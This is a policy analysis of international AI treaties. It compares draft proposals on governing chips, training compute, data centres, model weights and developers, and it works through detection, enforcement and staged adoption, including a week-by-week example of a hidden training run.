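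This evidence is useful only if evaluators can act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public reports. It warns that the evaluators' work may achieve little if their findings do not influence development decisions.

### Fines, licences and protected companies

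A government has strong leverage over a private developer that it wants to control. It can fine the company, withdraw its licence, search its offices or prosecute its managers. This leverage depends partly on the size of the penalty. California can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, which is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion research budget. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

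None of this works on a company whose government wants it to break the treaty. The government can pay the fine, ignore the missing licence or move the project into a ministry. Other states can blacklist the company, freeze its foreign assets and refuse visas to its staff, but a laboratory that sells nothing abroad has little to lose. Even an exporter may survive with enough support at home. The United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and Huawei has since become a leading Chinese supplier of AI chips.

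A treaty could penalise the state instead. If a government refused to stop a violation by one of its developers, suppliers could halt chip sales to every developer in the country. Companies that had obeyed the rules would suffer too, and might press their government to enforce the treaty. But like any chip embargo, this would act too slowly to stop a training run already under way.

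## The smallest workable set for each kind of treaty

None of the five objects passes all seven tests, so most treaties would have to combine several.

| Test | AI chips | Training compute | Data centres | Model weights | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Strong now, but the number needed is falling | Strong now, but the amount needed is falling | Partial: a run can use many sites | Partial: a rival can train its own model | Strong, though a small team may be enough |
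| Distinguishability | Weak: the same chips train and run models | Partial: training leaves a pattern that operators can disguise | Weak: the chips inside are not visible | Partial: tests can show danger but not safety | Partial: secret projects look like other work |
| Countability | Strong: chips can carry serial numbers | Partial: needs trustworthy records | Strong for declared sites | None: copies are almost free | Partial: a company can split itself up |
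| Detectability | Weak: a single chip leaves no trace | Weak: no signal reaches other countries | Good above 10 megawatts, poor below | None | Good for companies, poor for secret laboratories |
| Tolerable intrusion | Good: a count reveals little | Partial: records can expose experiments | Partial: visits reveal equipment and customers | Partial: a hash is safe, but testing needs access | Weak: evaluators see trade secrets |
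| Durability | Partial | Weak: thresholds go out of date | Weak: sites can shrink | Good: a rule can follow the finished model | Fairly good: companies change slowly |
| Leverage | Strong over new chips, slow over old ones | Only through chips, power or cloud companies | Fast, but the host controls the switch | Almost none after copying | Strong at home, weak against a protected company |

Rules on chips and data centres complement each other. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what they contain, and chips are hard to find but easy to count once located. Training compute is closest to what most treaties are meant to limit, but inspectors can measure it only if they have access to the chips or the data centres. Rules on weights and developers cover ways of obtaining a dangerous model that would not show up in a hardware inventory.

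### Four aims and what each requires

For four possible aims, the table shows what a state could do if negotiators left out one object.

| Aim | Object left out | Violation that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large training runs | Training compute | Train in a declared building and call the work inference |
| | Data centres | Train in a building that nobody has listed |
| A cap on training | Training compute | Exceed the cap on chips that inspectors have counted |
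| | Chips | Divert new chips to many small sites |
| | Data centres | Use old chips in a building that inspectors may not enter |
| A halt to more capable AI | Training compute, chips or data centres | The same as under a cap |
| | Developers | Find better methods and train a stronger model within the size limit |
| Keeping dangerous models from spreading | Weights | Publish a model or hand it to an ally |
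| | Developers | Leave a model badly guarded, or let others copy it through its answers |
| | Chips | Buy the hardware to train a similar model |

A notice treaty can work without governing chips if its threshold is high. To finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a state needs about 32,000 H100s drawing nearly 50 megawatts, and a site that large is hard to hide. The state could spread the chips over dozens of small buildings, but it would lose efficiency and risk exposure at each one just to keep a training run secret. At a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,200 chips and 5 megawatts would be enough to finish in the same time. Satellites may miss a site that small, so the treaty would also need a chip registry.

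A cap gives a state a stronger motive to cheat, because cheating can gain it a model that others have agreed not to build. The treaty therefore has to govern chips, training compute and data centres. A state could also continue training an old model whose earlier compute nobody can verify, but the treaty can address this without governing weights. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of any model that predates the agreement, so inspectors have to measure only the compute the state adds. If the parties also fear theft, the treaty needs duties on weights and developers too.

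A halt also has to cover developers' research. A harsher halt could govern fewer things. If states destroyed their AI chips and closed the supply chain, nobody would have to check what the chips were computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using existing AI services.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would not be enough if existing models could do much of the forbidden research. The treaty would then also have to control how people use those models, which they expect to require more invasive checks. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. That judgement is more than a year old, and AI systems have since taken on more of the research.

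No treaty can fully keep models from spreading, whatever it governs, because nobody can recall a copy. Rules on weights and developers make theft less likely, and rules on chips limit how many copies a thief can run. But limits on chip sales do little to stop a state that already has plenty of chips from training its own model. A treaty between the United States and China with this aim would therefore also need to cap training.

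### What the main drafts govern

MIRI's draft is the strictest of the main drafts. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. According to MIRI's summary, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve such a run on site, and an international technical body can pause it later. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

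The ban would cover training runs of a size that developers have already carried out many times. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and methods will probably improve before any treaty takes effect.

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, also aims to prevent superintelligence but sets much higher limits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it requires licences for training runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and bans those above 10²⁷. It also bans processing speeds above 10¹⁹ operations a second, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take just over three years.

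Miotti had earlier favoured a lower limit. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil recommended a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and would have required developers to show evidence of safety for some runs below it. Their draft treaty text, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, defines compute broadly enough to include the computation used to run a model.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would regulate use as well as training. His *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for developers to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would limit the total computation behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the processing speed used to produce that output to 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed limit would constrain a trained model that improves its answers by computing for longer. The proposal also includes legal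 liability and stricter safety standards for riskier systems.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, tracking of chips and their users, and controls on production and exports. The group behind it includes independent researchers and members of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and Koopmanschap and Barten classify that ceiling as a ban.

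Other drafts make permission to develop AI conditional. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory first proposed this treaty in *Time* magazine, according to its *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out*.

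Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear supply controls. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the controlled nuclear goods, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

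| Draft | Main objects | Oversight begins | Ban begins | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training compute, data centres, developers | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Use of existing models |
| *A Narrow Path* | Chips, training compute, data centres, developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Challenge inspections |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Chips, training and use of models, developers | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Search for hidden chips |
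| Compute Pause Button | Chips and their users, training compute | Varies by mechanism | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | Search for hidden chips |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Training compute, models, developers | A compute threshold | When institutes find the risk unacceptable | Depends on reliable tests |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chips, backed by national rules on training | 10²⁶ FLOP in the rules it builds on | When a regulator refuses a run | Little leverage over states that make their own chips |

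The gaps for the first four drafts are based partly on Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the drafts' policies. The lack of a search for hidden chips matters less under a high compute cap, because a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would need about 320,000 H100s and nearly 500 megawatts. As training methods improve, though, a much smaller site will be enough to train an equally capable model.

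The drafts also differ on which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects the threshold in national rules to rise, so that it keeps covering only the few largest models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering theirs whenever a model reaches the same scores on a broad set of capability tests with less compute. They would include a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

### Objections to the drafts

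Societies have handled most dangerous technologies by building defences rather than restricting the technology, and some critics would do the same with AI. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may keep the advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, there could be a dangerous period before everyone has strengthened their systems. Defences may therefore not be enough, but it doesn't follow that a treaty would work better. A state that expects the treaty to fail still has reason to invest in defences.

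Others accept the danger but think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon take over the research needed to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem or that their developers could trust them to try. Commenters on the forum LessWrong were concerned that Scher and colleagues' draft has no exit plan. One reply was that the treaty creates an international body with the power to change the rules. That body could end the halt, but the draft only suggests when it might do so, for example after safety researchers have built up years of success.

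A treaty without hardware controls would be cheaper and less intrusive, and could rely on audits of companies and their models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach to American regulation does. In a treaty between rivals, however, auditors could examine only the developers they knew about. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids part of this problem by keeping a compute threshold, but its pause depends on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as an immature science. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify that a system is safe.

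The treaty would have to settle who bears the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two answers. Luca Righetti recommends tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to prove its model is safe. While rival governments disagreed, Righetti's approach would let a run continue and Miotti and Wasil's would stop it. Each government would probably prefer the strict rule for its rival and the lenient one for itself.

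*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* argues that *A Narrow Path* mostly sets aside the politics of enforcement. *A Narrow Path* relies on independent national agencies, company oversight and an international agreement. The critique considers how this plan would work in China, where officials may have reasons to protect local companies. Foreign inspectors with direct access to the hardware would make the treaty less dependent on those officials.

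### One violation, week by week

Suppose two rivals agree to cap training at 10²⁵ FLOP and to declare all large groups of chips. One keeps 10,000 H100-equivalents in an undeclared building, where they can reach the cap in 29 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. The treaty uses the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft, and the other rival is lucky enough to notice the building a week after training starts.

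| Week | Share of the cap by the week's end | If the suspected state cooperates | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 per cent | The rival's analysts notice unusual cooling equipment. The rival raises a formal concern on day 7. | The same |
| 2 | 48 per cent | The state replies within 36 hours and says by day 12 that the site is a cryptocurrency mine. The rival asks for an inspection on day 14. | The same |
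| 3 | 73 per cent if training continues | The treaty's council agrees on day 15. Inspectors enter on day 16, and the operator cuts the power on day 17, with 59 per cent done. | The state blocks the inspection. |
| 4 | 97 per cent if training continues | Inspectors count the chips and question staff. | The rival stops chip sales and freezes assets, but the chips keep running. |
| 5 | 100 per cent on day 29 | The chips stay off. | The run passes the cap. |

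In the cooperative case, the response takes ten days from the first complaint, so the rival has to notice the site by day 19. Faster arithmetic could remove this margin. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which would bring the same chips to the cap by about day 12, when the suspected state's explanation is due.

When the operator cuts the power on day 17, the run is still below the cap, so the only breach inspectors can prove is the failure to declare the chips. A treaty should therefore make hiding the chips a violation in itself, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, so that other states can act before training starts. If those states have a 5 per cent chance of finding the building each week, they have only about a 13 per cent chance of finding it in the first 19 days of a run, but 93 per cent if the chips sit there for a year beforehand. A state that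 plans to cheat will therefore start its run soon after the treaty takes effect, or before.

Chip records might not reveal that 10,000 chips are missing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million existing chips to remain untraced, and 10,000 would be only 1 per cent of that number.

Better training methods make the same violation harder to stop. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the parties would have to lower the cap by two-thirds each year to keep covering the same capability.

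| Years after the treaty begins | Cap (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | Chips needed to reach the cap in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 days | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 26 hours | 370 |

After two years, the hidden run would pass the cap before the state had to explain the site, even if the rival complained in the first hour. Or the state could run about 1,100 chips for the full 29 days, in a building whose cooling equipment looks like a hospital's. If the parties left the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP, the state would not have to cheat, because a permitted run could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the treaty began.

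On these assumptions, a cap alone may therefore work for only a year or two. To last longer, it needs either limits on research or a successful search for hidden chips before methods improve much. Licences that chips must renew would allow a faster response, but only on chips with the licensing mechanism. Keep the Future Human, the website for Aguirre's proposal, describes licences that each permit a small amount of computation, so withholding the next one soon stops the model.

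### Who decides on enforcement

Scher and colleagues' draft has the most detailed enforcement procedure of the six. Its executive council, whose first members are the United States and China, has to agree on other matters as well as inspections.

| Step | What the draft provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A reply within 36 hours and an explanation within five days | Any member can start it |
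| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country | The council |
| Stricter terms | More monitoring, or surrender of hardware | The council |
| Supply cut-off | Refusal to approve transfers of chips | The technical body, subject to a council member's veto |
| Sanctions | Trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans | The council can call for them; each state imposes its own |
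| Force | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Any member with "credible evidence" |

This arrangement makes it legally easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. Either of the two powers can veto an inspection of itself, but its rival can use force without the council's approval. The draft calls force a last resort, requires it to be proportionate, and makes the attacker publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an attacker on the council can block a finding against itself.

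The draft bases the right to use force on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so many governments would dispute that it applies to a training run. Members would also agree not to retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as aggression. A nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just been destroyed might not keep that promise.

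Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters violations better than a vague one, and they expect states to act in self-defence whatever a treaty's terms are. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher includes sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible responses. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, which makes a mistaken strike a serious possibility.

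A better procedure would let inspections go ahead without the suspect's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The AI treaty could adopt that rule with a larger council, or give each of the two powers a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not veto. The host could still refuse entry, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty.

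Other designs change who can stop a violation. Scher and colleagues mention putting switches inside each country's chip clusters so that the other country could permanently disable them. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes letting an international organisation and every participating state monitor and halt dangerous development anywhere. This would remove the veto, but it would also let more governments shut down another's computers by mistake or for political gain.

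Al Ramiah and colleagues put more weight on prevention. They compare chip licences and customer checks to an employer withholding tax from wages, and seizures and fines to collecting unpaid tax later. In the 29-day example, most penalties would come too late, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on prevention.

### States outside the treaty

Belfield's proposal and Scher and colleagues' proposal both make access to chips the main reward for joining. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members approve sales of AI chips to one another by default and refuse sales to anyone else by default. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members need the council's consent, because a country could join, build a factory and then leave.

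Members may not sell outsiders any advanced chip without authorisation, and the draft's definition of "advanced" includes the processors in ordinary phones. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries under monitoring, unless members decided to block that too. Like members, they would face the threat of force if they tried to develop superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. The coalition could put great pressure on those states, but they would have little say in the treaty's terms. The council can amend the treaty by its own consensus, and its amendments bind every member. A state that objected could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

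That condition is meant to prevent a state from using the treaty to build up hardware before leaving it. It would be hard to enforce against a major power, which could keep its chips as North Korea kept its weapons programme.

Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because it makes most advanced AI chips and many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

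### Adopting a treaty in stages

Negotiators could begin with the aim that needs the fewest objects and add others later. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China declare common principles, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking AI hardware.
2. They set up secure communication channels, notify each other of major training runs, and exchange confidential reports each year on important systems and the location and capacity of data centres.
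3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and security.
6. States allow its development under continued supervision.

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage once it is operating. That stage would also include most elements of a notice treaty, but not inspections to confirm the reports.

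Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would instead start with unique identities for advanced chips and a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later security features on the chips. After that, it would use access to chips to reinforce international safeguards. Suppliers could begin without China, but Beijing might then see the agreement as another export control.

Stages also give a state time to hide hardware. Scher and colleagues consider requiring the largest clusters to register first, since they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Their draft gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but in their more detailed timetable they expect the smallest to take until the second year. A state could use that time to divide a large cluster into smaller ones, although the draft forbids this.

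States should therefore begin with the records they cannot reconstruct later. They can tighten a training threshold at any time, but every month of untracked sales adds chips that inspectors will have to look for. Even if a first treaty requires only notice of large training runs, a chip registry should start with it. Each government could keep its own register at first and give the other a hash of it. The hash would commit each government to its figures, which inspectors could check once a cap was agreed.
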